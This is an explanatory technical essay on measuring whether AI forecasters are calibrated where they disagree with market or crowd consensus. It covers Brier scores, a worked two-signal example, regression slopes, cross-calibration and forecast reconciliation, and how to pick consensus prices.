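# Testing whether AI forecasters are calibrated where they disagree with the consensus

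## Calibration, consensus and why disagreements need their own test

A probability forecast gives a number between 0 and 1 to an event that may or may not happen, such as a 0.7 (or 70%) chance of rain tomorrow. Meteorologists have made such forecasts for about a century. AI forecasters are much newer. They are language models, alone or with search tools and added programs, that give probabilities for future events. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it is that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes, the system gave a probability of 7% and a list of 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

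A single forecast can't be graded from one outcome. If an AI gives a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040 and they do, the forecast was either bad or unlucky, and there is no way to tell which. So evaluators collect many forecasts, wait for the outcomes and average the scores. This works less well when someone has already published good probabilities for the same events. Most of the AI's forecasts will then be close to the published ones, and the average will mostly measure how good those were. The few forecasts that differ are the ones that could change people's decisions.

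### The Brier score and calibration

The usual score for probability forecasts comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives an example in which a market put an event at 0.60, an AI put it at 0.80, and the event happened. The AI scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 and the market scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. If the event had not happened, the AI would have scored 0.64 and the market 0.36. A forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25 either way.

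Brier summed the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and must be halved to match today's scale. After halving, his ten sample forecasts score 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

Because the error is squared, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the true chance of an event and p is the forecast. The second term is due to luck, and the forecast doesn't affect it. The first is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

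Calibration is a narrower virtue. A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen in a share p of cases: of all the events put at 80%, about 80% should occur. To check this, evaluators sort the forecasts into ranges and count. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange for bets on events, to five language models, giving them the question and its rules but no price. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced:

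| Range of forecasts | Number of forecasts | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| 10–20% | 32 | 15.1% | 18.8% |
| 20–30% | 42 | 24.8% | 33.3% |
| 30–40% | 31 | 35.9% | 35.5% |
| 40–50% | 36 | 43.9% | 33.3% |
| 50–60% | 34 | 56.6% | 35.3% |
| 60–70% | 29 | 64.1% | 72.4% |
| 70–80% | 24 | 75.1% | 54.2% |
| 80–90% | 16 | 85.4% | 68.8% |
| 90–100% | 20 | 94.6% | 70.0% |

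A reliability diagram plots these ten points with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would lie on the diagonal. Here the points at the far left are above the diagonal and those at the far right are below it, which indicates overconfidence. Events the model gave almost no chance happened 20% of the time, and events it gave a near-certain chance happened only 70% of the time.

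The expected calibration error summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average distance between the last two columns, weighted by the number of forecasts in each row. For these 300 forecasts, it is 0.120, or 12 percentage points.

A forecaster can have a low calibration error without being able to tell which events are more likely. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "cat, 70%" for each of ten pictures, seven of which show cats. Its expected calibration error is zero, but its answers don't distinguish the cats from the other pictures. Similarly, about 40% of the events in Nel's 300 questions happened, so a forecaster who gave that base rate every time would have had no calibration error, compared with 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5, but a worse Brier score (0.241 compared with 0.227).

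The choice of probability ranges can also make a large difference. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven ranges of equal width, and the three diagrams differ drastically.

Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, worked out in 1973 how calibration fits inside the Brier score. His split has three parts:

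Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration error. It is the squared distance between the average forecast in each range and the share of those events that happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Despite the name, a higher value is worse. Resolution is the squared distance between each range's share and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way, and it measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the questions. The split is exact if all the forecasts within each range are the same and approximate otherwise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the table gives 0.020 − 0.034 + 0.241 = 0.227, which is the Brier score that Nel reports.

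So the model lost 0.020 to poor calibration (reliability) and gained 0.034 by telling the questions apart (resolution). Reliability is easier to fix. As the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note, a user can always correct it after the fact. If events forecast at 95% happen 70% of the time, the user can read 95% as 70%. This kind of relabelling can't improve resolution, which depends on what the forecaster knows.

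### Where a consensus probability comes from

For many public questions, a decent probability already exists before an AI makes a forecast. One source is betting markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where a typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% and sees a price of 60 cents expects to make 10 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% sells. The price settles roughly where the money on the two sides balances, and people read 60 cents as a 60% chance, though fees, thin trading and other flaws make this reading imperfect. Buyers and sellers quote slightly different prices at any moment, so Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the midpoint at the AI's deadline for committing to a forecast.

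The other source is a crowd of forecasters who bet no money. On the website Metaculus, users enter probabilities and the site combines them. The simplest way to combine them is to take the median, which is the middle forecast when they are sorted. If five people give 20%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 90%, the median is 35%, while the mean is 43% because the 90% forecast pulls it up.

Some crowds forecast more accurately than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularized the term "superforecasters" for the most accurate forecasters through his forecasting tournaments of the 2010s. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes them as people with proven forecasting track records. Their median forecast is the human benchmark that AI developers most often want to beat. Metaculus calls its comparable group Pro Forecasters.

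The consensus is the probability from a market price or a combined human crowd forecast at the moment the AI forecasts. The gap is the signed difference between the two, the AI's probability minus the consensus. For example, an AI at 80% against a market at 60% has a gap of +20 points.

Murphy's split shows why the gap matters so much. When the AI and the market forecast the same questions, the uncertainty term is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. As Nechepurenko and Shuvalov explain, the AI can then get a better Brier score than the market through better calibration or better resolution. A well-functioning market is already close to calibrated, so the AI can gain little there and could lose a good deal. To beat the market, it mainly has to separate events that the market gives the same price. This means departing from that price on some of them, because an AI that repeats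 the market's prices gets exactly the market's score.

### How the average loses the cases that matter

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions for which a good consensus exists. On 90 of them it lands near the consensus and is 1 percentage point away from the true chance. On the other 10 it departs from the consensus and is 25 points away from the true chance. Its mean calibration error is

(90 × 1 + 10 × 25) / 100 = 3.4 points.

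An average error of 3.4 points looks excellent next to Claude Opus 4.5's 12. Yet anyone who acted on the AI's 10 disagreements with the consensus would have relied on forecasts that were wrong by 25 points every time. If the AI were exactly right on those 10 questions and unchanged on the other 90, its average error would fall to 0.9 points. Replacing worthless disagreements with perfect ones therefore lowers the average error by only 2.5 points, a difference that a slightly different choice of ranges could hide.

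The Brier score does a little better, though still not well, because squaring makes big errors count for more. By the formula for the expected score, the errors in the first case add 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.25², or about 0.006, nearly all of it from the 10 departures. But the luck term for an event with a true chance of 70% is 0.21, so an increase of 0.006 is very hard to see in the total.

An AI can look calibrated on a reliability diagram even if its forecasts are miscalibrated where it disagrees with the consensus. The diagram groups forecasts by the probability the AI gave, regardless of the consensus, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the AI gives 60% on twenty questions. The market gives 40% on ten of them, and four of those events happen. It gives 80% on the other ten, and eight happen. Twelve of the twenty events happen, which is 60%, so the AI's point lies exactly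 on the diagonal. But the AI was 20 points too high on the first ten questions and 20 points too low on the other ten, while the market's forecasts matched the outcomes in both groups.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes this as a general hazard in datasets that mix different kinds of case, where the diagram can look fine while substantial local errors remain. For users who worry that an average hides large errors, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends a common remedy, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest distance in any one range. It doesn't help here. The maximum is also zero for the twenty questions above, and it would detect the 25-point errors in the earlier example only if those ten forecasts happened to fall into ranges of their own. The evaluator therefore has to separate the disagreements from the other forecasts before measuring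 calibration.

The disagreement set consists of the questions on which the gap between the AI's forecast and the consensus exceeds a threshold the evaluator sets in advance. In most test sets, this set is small. One reason is that some AI forecasters see the consensus before they answer and can copy it. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led the language models on the market questions of ForecastBench, a running public benchmark, by more or less copying the prices in its prompt. Its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. A forecaster can also agree with the consensus without copying it, because any sensible forecast will be close to the price when a question is all but settled. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within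 5 points of 0 or 100%.

### Who needs the separate test

An average score is enough for a developer who wants to know whether this year's model is better than last year's, but not for someone who already has the consensus forecast.

Suppose a policy office is watching a market on whether a ceasefire will last the year, and the price is 30%. If the AI gives 31%, the office will do what it already planned, perhaps with a little more confidence. If the AI gives 60%, the office may want to redraft its plans, and the AI's record on near-settled questions won't help it decide. A grant-maker deciding whether to fund preparations for an epidemic is in the same position. Disagreement matters even more to a trader, who has no bet to make if the AI agrees with the price. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy,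 lists expert and Metaculus probabilities next to those of three AI systems. AI forecasts that match the others don't change anyone's estimate, so readers only have to decide which to believe when the forecasts differ.

One could object that this undersells AI forecasters, because much of their use is on questions where no consensus exists. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, and that hiring superforecasters for anything else costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, adds in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that people making decisions need to know why something is likely and what would change it, which they can't learn from a probability alone. Both points seem right, but if anything they make the test more pressing.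 An AI's departures from the market price are some of the best available evidence about its own judgement, and if it has only ever tracked the price, there is little evidence of how it will do on a question without one.

By late 2026, leading AI forecasters were statistically close to skilled humans on average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several systems level with superforecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that Metaculus's Pro Forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin easily explained by chance. Users can therefore no longer assume that such a system is wrong when it disagrees with the consensus, which makes its calibration in those cases a practical question.

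## What a calibrated forecaster should show where it disagrees

A well-calibrated AI will generally not be calibrated on the questions where it disagrees with the consensus. This is true even if it makes the best possible use of everything it has read, because the disagreement is itself evidence. When a competent crowd gives 20% to an event that the AI puts at 70%, the crowd has quite possibly seen something that the AI missed.

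### An example with two signals

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the answer to half of them is yes. On each question, the AI finds one piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, so it forecasts 70% when the evidence points to yes and 30% when it points to no. The crowd has a different piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, so it forecasts 80% or 20%. The two pieces of evidence go wrong independently, and neither side sees the other's forecast.

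Of the 500 events that happen, the AI's evidence points to yes on 350, and the crowd's evidence also points to yes on 80% of those 350, which is 280. Of the 500 that don't happen, the AI's evidence wrongly points to yes on 150, and the crowd's does too on 20% of those 150, which is 30. So the AI is at 70% and the crowd at 80% on 310 questions, and 280 of those events happen. The other rows are calculated the same way.

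| AI | Crowd | Gap (points) | Questions | Events that happen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | −10 | 310 | 280 | 90% |
| 70% | 20% | +50 | 190 | 70 | 37% |
| 30% | 80% | −50 | 190 | 120 | 63% |
| 30% | 20% | +10 | 310 | 30 | 10% |

The AI and the crowd are both perfectly calibrated. The AI gives 70% on 500 questions, and 350 of those events happen. The crowd gives 80% on 500 questions, and 400 happen. But where the AI gives 70% and the crowd gives 20%, the event happens only 37% of the time. The AI's 70% forecasts are still right on average because, where the crowd also considers the event likely, it happens 90% of the time.

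The crowd isn't calibrated on the disagreements either, though it is closer than the AI. It gives 20% to events that happen 37% of the time. On the 380 questions where the two forecasts differ by 50 points, the AI's Brier score is 0.343 and the crowd's is 0.261. Both would have done better by giving 50% every time, which scores 0.25. These questions are hard for everyone because one side's evidence is misleading on each of them.

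### When the consensus has nothing to add

A forecast p is calibrated given the consensus q if, for every pair of values p and q take, the event happens in a share p of those cases. Strähl and Ziegel (2017) prove in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that, for yes-or-no events, this holds exactly when p is the best forecast anyone could make from p and q together. An AI that is calibrated on its own therefore meets this condition only if q adds no information about the outcome beyond what p already provides.

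A price-blind AI, meaning one that forecasts without seeing the consensus, can pass this test only if the crowd has no relevant knowledge that the AI lacks. Failure is therefore the expected result and doesn't show that the AI is defective. The AI in the example uses all the information in its evidence. Its forecasts mislead only a reader who also has the crowd's forecast and ignores it.

A price-aware AI sees the consensus, so it should be calibrated even where it disagrees. Strähl and Ziegel call a forecaster "cross-ideal" if she makes optimal use of the other forecasters' information as well as her own. In the example, such an AI would combine the two forecasts by multiplying their odds, as Bayes' rule requires when the prior odds are even and the evidence is independent. A forecast of 70% is odds of 7 to 3 and 20% is odds of 1 to 4, which multiply to 7 to 12, or 37%. Similarly, 70% and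 80% give 28 to 3, or 90%. These are the frequencies in the table, so the AI would be calibrated in every row. Its Brier score over the 1,000 questions would be 0.143, compared with 0.16 for the crowd and 0.21 for the price-blind AI.

The price-aware AI would also disagree with the crowd by much less. Where the price-blind AI is 50 points from the crowd, the price-aware one is only 17 points away. Large disagreements are therefore harder to collect from an AI that uses the price well, but readers can believe the ones they find.

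An AI can pass the test without contributing anything if it copies a calibrated price, and GPT-4.5 came close to copying the price on ForecastBench. But an AI that passes and also departs from the price has contributed something. Strähl and Ziegel show that a forecaster who is calibrated given everyone's forecasts, including her own, has the best expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule.

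### The slope and its landmarks

Most AI forecasters will fall somewhere between useless and fully believable on their disagreements, so a pass-or-fail test wastes information. A regression can measure where they fall. Let y be the outcome (1 or 0) and fit a straight line through the origin:

y − q = b × (p − q)

The left side is the outcome minus the consensus, and the right side is the gap times the slope b. The least-squares estimate of b is the sum of (y − q)(p − q) over all questions, divided by the sum of (p − q)².

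When the AI gives 70% and the crowd gives 20%, the event happens 37% of the time. That is 17 points above the crowd's forecast, or 0.34 of the 50-point gap. The ratio is the same when the AI's forecast is 50 points below the crowd's. In both cases, the event's frequency is about a third of the way from the crowd's forecast to the AI's.

Economists have long used regressions of this kind. In *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, Fair and Shiller (1990) regressed actual growth in US output on the predictions of two models to see what information each contained that the other lacked. The slope b is the weight on p in a version of their regression where the two weights must add up to one, since q + b(p − q) equals bp + (1 − b)q. A forecast "encompasses" another if it already contains all the useful information in the other. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*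 (2026) tests for encompassing in recession probabilities, using a probit regression (a type suited to yes-or-no outcomes) on the log-odds of a new model and a benchmark. In most cases, the benchmark added nothing once the new model's forecast was in the regression. In the few exceptions, the new model still had a much larger coefficient.

**A slope above 0** means that the AI adds information to the consensus. Anyone holding the consensus forecast could lower their Brier score by moving part of the way towards the AI's forecast, and b is the fraction that lowers it most. In the example, moving 0.34 of the way from 20% to 70% gives 37%, which is exactly right.

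An AI's forecasts can improve on the market's even if the AI has no information about the questions. Suppose a market is overconfident, so that events it prices at 90% happen 80% of the time and events it prices at 10% happen 20% of the time. An AI that gives 50% to every question would have a slope of 0.25 against this market, just by pulling the forecasts towards the middle. To rule this out, an evaluator can correct the market's miscalibration before computing the gaps.

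**A slope above 0.5** means that the AI beats the consensus on these questions. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (2020) proves that two different forecasts have equal expected squared errors only if the expected outcome lies exactly midway between them. On a set of questions, the corresponding result is an identity:

score edge = (2b − 1) × average squared gap

The score edge is the consensus's Brier score minus the AI's, so a positive edge means the AI did better. It equals (2 × slope − 1) times the mean squared gap between the two forecasts. For the 380 large disagreements, this gives (2 × 0.337 − 1) × 0.25 = −0.082, which matches the difference between 0.261 and 0.343. The formula also explains why score edges tend to look small. Even with a perfect slope of 1, an AI whose forecasts differ from the consensus by 10 points beats it by only 0.01.

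**A slope of 1** means that outcomes move by the full gap on average, as they should if a reader can take the AI's forecasts at face value. If the AI is calibrated given the consensus, the slope must be 1 apart from sampling error. This is true whatever threshold defines the disagreement set, because the evaluator picks the questions using only p and q. A slope above 1 means the AI was right to depart from the consensus but didn't go far enough.

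A slope of 1 is necessary for calibration but not sufficient, because the slope is an average. Suppose the AI gives 60% and the market 40% on 100 questions, and 70 of the events happen. On another 100 questions the AI gives 80% and the market 60%, and again 70 happen. The AI is 20 points above the market on every question, and the events happen 30 points more often than the market forecast in the first group and 10 points more often in the second. Those average to 20 points, so the slope is exactly 1, yet the AI's forecasts are 10 points too low in the first group and 10 points too high in the second. An evaluator who finds a slope of 1 therefore still has to compare the AI's forecasts with how often the events happen in each group.

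Small gaps can distort the slope. In the example, the slope is 0.25 over all 1,000 questions but 0.34 over the large disagreements. When the AI gives 70% and the crowd gives 80%, the gap is negative, so the regression treats the AI's forecast as evidence for a probability below 80%. But the AI's evidence points to yes, and the event happens 90% of the time. The slope on these questions is about −1, even though the AI's forecast is useful confirmation. This is one reason to compute the slope only on the disagreement set.

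### How much the two sides share

The 90% in that row depends on the AI and the crowd having separate evidence. If both had read the same newspaper article, the second forecast would add little information, and the event would happen about as often as the better-informed side expected.

Statisticians who combine forecasts often "extremize" the average, which means pushing it away from the middle to account for evidence the forecasters don't share. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because its members are knowledgeable and work together. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) recommends heavy extremizing for forecasts from widely different sources. Whether an AI and a market count as widely different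 has to be tested, and the answer probably varies a lot between a question about an obscure election and one about next month's interest rates.

Sharing also affects the slope. If both forecasters are calibrated, the slope over a full set of questions works out as

b = (V − C) / [(V − C) + (W − C)]

where V is the variance of the AI's forecasts, W is the variance of the consensus forecasts and C is the covariance between them, which measures how far they move together. For a calibrated forecaster, the variance of the forecasts is the same as the resolution in Murphy's split of the Brier score. In the example V is 0.04, W is 0.09 and C is 0.0144, which gives the 0.25 above. If the two shared more evidence, so that C rose to 0.03, the slope would fall to 0.14. What they have in common cancels out, and the slope compares what each has alone. It exceeds 0.5 exactly when the AI has the higher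 resolution.

Suppose the crowd in the example saw both pieces of evidence, while the AI still saw only one. The crowd would then give 90%, 37%, 63% or 10%. The AI's 70% would still be calibrated overall, but whenever the AI gave 70% and the crowd gave 37%, the event would happen 37% of the time, and the slope would be 0. A price-blind AI that reads public news about a heavily traded market may be close to this position. If instead the AI had everything the crowd had, the slope would be 1.

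Two calibrated forecasters can disagree widely. *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) shows that their average gap is at most 2r(1 − r), where r is the base rate, and so never more than 50 percentage points. The average gap equals 2r(1 − r) when one forecaster always gives the base rate and the other is always certain and right. *Contradictory predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) proves that two calibrated forecasters can differ by 1 − δ or more in at most 2δ/(1 + δ) of cases, for any δ below one half. With δ = 0.2, that allows gaps of 80 points or more on up to a third of questions. Both results assume that the two forecasters would agree if they had the same information.

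Two forecasters can reach this limit without either making a mistake. In one example, 200 of 600 events happen. The AI finds decisive proof that 100 of them will happen and gives those 100%, and the crowd does the same for the other 100. Each gives 20% to its remaining 500 events, which is calibrated because 100 of those happen. The AI and the crowd are 80 points apart on each of the 200 events that happen, and each time one of them is certain and right.

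The slope on these disagreements is 0.5, which correctly suggests that the AI and the crowd are equally good overall. But which one a user should trust depends on the direction of the disagreement. When the AI is above the crowd, the slope is 1 and the event always happens, but when it is below the crowd, the slope is 0 and the AI is always wrong. Evaluators can see this only if they analyze the two directions separately.

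### Cross-calibration

The row-by-row check in the example is a small version of a formal test that Feinberg and Stewart (2008) call cross-calibration in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*. They divide the probabilities from 0 to 1 into equal ranges. In each period, every forecaster names a range for the next event before seeing the others' choices. The tester groups the periods by the combination of ranges named and, for each combination that keeps recurring, tracks how often the event happens. A forecaster passes if, for every such combination, this frequency settles inside the range he named. With only one forecaster, this is the ordinary calibration test.

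Their example has two experts forecasting unemployment. Suppose one repeatedly gives a 40% chance of a rise in periods when the other gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so at least one expert must fail this test if its probability ranges are narrow enough to separate the two forecasts, though both could pass an ordinary calibration test.

The test was a response to a problem with testing forecasters one at a time. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had shown that a "false expert", who sees only past results and knows nothing about the process behind them, can pass a calibration test on any sequence of events. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days he gave 40% and on less than 50% of the days he gave 50%. He picks one of those two forecasts at random for tomorrow, in proportions that keep both records from drifting far from calibration, whatever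 the weather does. Later authors extended the result to every test that follows a single expert's forecasts period by period and is sure to pass an expert who knows the true probabilities.

A false expert can't rely on bookkeeping to pass when a well-informed rival is tested alongside him. Feinberg and Stewart show that a true expert, who knows the probability of each event given the history so far, passes cross-calibration with probability one whatever the others do. If the false expert keeps naming a clearly different range from hers, the frequency of the event in those periods matches her range, and he fails. To pass, he has to name her range or a neighbouring one in all but a finite number of periods. Without her knowledge, any strategy he picks is certain to fail except under a set of true processes that is small in a topological sense.

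A developer can make an AI look calibrated on a reliability diagram by relabelling its forecasts, but relabelling can't fix the table of two signals. The AI gives 70% both in the row where events happen 90% of the time and in the row where they happen 37% of the time, so any new label for 70% will be wrong in at least one row.

Real markets aren't true experts, though, and the guarantees are weaker without one. If there is no true expert and the other forecasters' strategies are fixed, a false expert can find a strategy that passes. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter version of the test, with ranges that don't share a boundary. Two false experts almost never both pass it, provided that they don't coordinate their random choices, but it also fails some true experts, such as one whose probabilities approach a boundary from below. The results also concern the long run. They carry over to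 finite records, but there may be no single length of record that is enough for every strategy.

A less demanding test is enough for a tester who only wants to know which of two forecasters is better. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, rank the two by likelihood ratio. For each forecaster, the tester multiplies together the probabilities given to what actually happened, then scales the two products so that they add up to one. Questions on which the forecasters agree multiply both products by the same number, so only the questions on which they disagree affect the result.

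A high rank doesn't mean that the forecaster is right. In the paper's example, rain depends on the toss of a fair coin, and one forecaster always gives 60% while the other always gives 10%. If it rains on five of ten days, the first has a rank of 0.993, even though the true chance is 50% and both are wrong every day. The slope would be more informative here. If the consensus is 10% and the AI gives 60%, the slope is 0.8, because the observed 50% is 80% of the way from the consensus to the AI's forecast. The AI is much closer to the true chance than the consensus is, but it moved a little too far from the consensus.

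### Correcting forecasters that disagree

Showing that one side must be wrong is more useful if the error can be corrected. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) prove that when two models disagree enough, the disagreement can always be used to improve at least one of them.

Suppose two models differ by more than ε on a share α of cases. Sort those cases by which model is higher. At least one of the two piles must contain a share α/2 or more of all cases. Within that pile, one model is always higher by more than ε, so their average forecasts differ by at least ε. The actual share of events that happen can't be within ε/2 of two numbers that far apart, except when it lies exactly midway. So at least one model misses by ε/2 or more on average, and

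(size of the pile) × (average miss)² ≥ (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8

For example, if an AI and a market differ by more than 20 points on 100 of 1,000 questions, then on some group of at least 50 of those 100, either the AI's or the market's average forecast is off by at least 10 points. The evaluator can identify this group from the forecasts alone, before any outcome is known.

The correction adds the average miss to each of the faulty model's forecasts in the group, so that they are right on average. This lowers the model's Brier score by exactly the size of the group times the squared miss. (Multicalibration methods, which calibrate a model within many groups at once, use the same step.) The procedure then compares the two models again and repeats until they differ by more than ε on less than a share α of cases. Each round lowers one of the Brier scores by at least a fixed amount, and scores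 can't go below zero, so the procedure has to end.

In the two-signal example, with ε at 15 points, α at 5% and rounding ignored, the AI has the larger miss on the 190 questions where it gives 70% and the crowd gives 20%, so its forecast moves from 70% to 37%. On the mirror-image questions, it moves from 30% to 63%. The crowd is still 17 points away, which is over the threshold, so its forecasts of 20% and 80% also move to 37% and 63%. After these four rounds, the AI's Brier score has fallen from 0.21 to 0.168 and the crowd's from 0.16 to 0.149. The corrected AI is no longer price-blind, because its forecast now depends on the crowd's.

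The procedure changes nothing on the other 620 questions. The gap there is only 10 points, so the AI stays at 70% and the crowd at 80%, although the events happen 90% of the time. Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. It moves the forecasts towards the truth while it runs, but it stops once the models agree, even if they are wrong.

The procedure seems to work fast in practice. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models predicting outcomes such as income, credit risk and reoffending. The pairs had similar accuracy but differed by more than 20 points on at least 5% of cases. Every run ended within seven rounds, although the theorem's upper limit was never below 344, and the disagreement nearly always fell to zero. With more than two models, the result depends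 on the order in which they are reconciled. On one income dataset, the final squared error was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another.

These results come from large collections of similar cases, and it's unclear how far they apply to forecasts of world events. Roth and colleagues assume that the data are a random sample from a stable source and that nobody used them to build either model. The amount of data needed also grows steeply as disagreements become rarer, so a few dozen contested forecasts won't be enough. Another practical difference is that nobody can edit a market's price, so a reader can only change how she interprets it.

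The theorem also doesn't show which side is wrong. Before the outcomes are known, it implies only that at least one side is, and the outcomes may show that both are, as in the example. Even then, no amount of data can reveal the true probability of a single event. Roth and colleagues imagine two worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God picked half the days at random before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The weather records would look the same in both, so no test of forecasts against outcomes could tell them apart.

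They consider the complaint of a man they call Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. He takes no comfort in the models' agreement about everyone else. They reply that such cases are rare enough to deserve extra effort, such as a panel of experts.

A policy office is in a similar position when the market probability of a ceasefire is 30% and an AI's forecast is 60%. If earlier gaps of this kind had a slope of 0.34, about 40% would be a sensible working figure. But that figure describes a class of questions, and the office still has to judge whether this ceasefire belongs in it. A different class could give a different answer. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and neither cross-calibration nor reconciliation solves it.

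## Choosing the consensus and marking the disagreements

Measuring disagreement requires a consensus figure that reflects what forecasters currently think. If the AI gives 60% and the evaluator has copied 40% from a market where nobody has traded for a month, the test counts a 20-point gap from an outdated price as a disagreement with the consensus. Errors like this end up in the disagreement set because a figure that misstates the consensus tends to produce a large gap.

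### Whose probability to use

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) is a technical report on an AI system that searches the news, runs a language model ten times on each question and combines the results. On ForecastBench's market questions, the system's Brier score was 0.075, compared with 0.097 for the market price, 0.104 for the median of a public survey and 0.074 for the superforecaster median. The system therefore did better than the market and the public, but about the same as the superforecasters.

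The kind of market matters too. In the report's regressions, the AI's slope is 0.87 on ForecastBench's market questions and 0.33 on a set of questions from heavily traded markets. Some of this difference may come from the prompts, since the 0.075 matches the runs in which the AI saw the price. Even so, an evaluator who pools thinly and heavily traded markets will get a slope that describes neither. The sensible consensus to use is the one the user would otherwise act on.

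In markets with very little trading, the price may not be anyone's forecast. On Manifold, where users bet play money, the person who creates a market sets its first probability, and the default is 50%. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) uses this opening probability when nobody had bet by the relevant date. If the creator kept the default, an AI that gives a far-fetched event a 3% chance falls 47 points below the market, even though nobody forecast 50%. Requiring a minimum trading volume prevents this. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) required at least $5,000 of trading in each of its 150 Kalshi markets.

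Even a busy exchange has several prices at once. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, so offers at 34 and 40 cents appear as 37%. If the two are more than 10 cents apart, the site shows the last trade instead. With offers at 30 and 45 cents and a last trade at 44, the site would show 44% even though the midpoint is 37.5%, and that trade could be weeks old. Evaluators should save both offers and drop markets where the offers are far apart. If a forecast differs from the midpoint by less than half the spread, the difference is also no use to a trader, who would have to buy at 40 cents in the first example.

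The AI forecast and the market price must also refer to the same question. In February 2026, FutureSearch gave a 78% chance that xAI would have a top-ranked AI model that year, when the Kalshi price was 50%. Its written rationale was mainly that xAI had probably already held the top spot in January. FutureSearch estimated about a 60% chance that this would count under Kalshi's rules, so the gap was partly a disagreement about how those rules would be applied.

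### Biases in the prices themselves

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket to check how well prices match outcomes. For each subject and each stretch of time before a market closes, Le estimates how much to multiply the price's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that the adjusted prices match how often the events happened. A multiplier of 1 means that prices need no adjustment. A multiplier above 1 means that they are too close to 50%, and one below 1 means that they are too extreme.

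Applied to a contract at 70 cents, Le's multipliers for Kalshi give these probabilities:

| Subject | 3–6 hours before closing | 2–7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 68% | 71% | 81% |
| Crypto | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Weather | 65% | 73% | 76% |

The figures exclude Le's separate correction for a general lean towards yes or no. Politics is the clear outlier, and political prices are compressed in the same way on Polymarket.

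Suppose an AI gives 83% to a political contract that trades at 70 cents a few days before closing. The gap is +13 points and the forecast will be right on average, but anyone could have got 83% from a table of past prices and outcomes. So it's worth computing the gap twice, once from the raw price and once from the price corrected for known bias. The raw gap matters to a trader, who can profit from the bias. The corrected gap is better evidence that the forecast reflects information about the event itself.

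The correction has to come from markets that closed before the test began, and it should be coarse. Trades on the same event share an outcome, and accounting for this makes Le's standard errors about 50 times larger. Roughly half of the variation among Le's 216 combinations of subject, time and trade size is noise. A single correction for political markets seems defensible, but 216 separate corrections would introduce new errors.

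### The same moment for both

On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI's Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July. The price of a contract that paid out if Grok 4 was released by the end of the year jumped to between 95 and 99 cents. If an evaluator had compared an AI forecast from that evening with the market price from that morning, the forecast would have been higher than the price and right, simply because the AI had access to the announcement.

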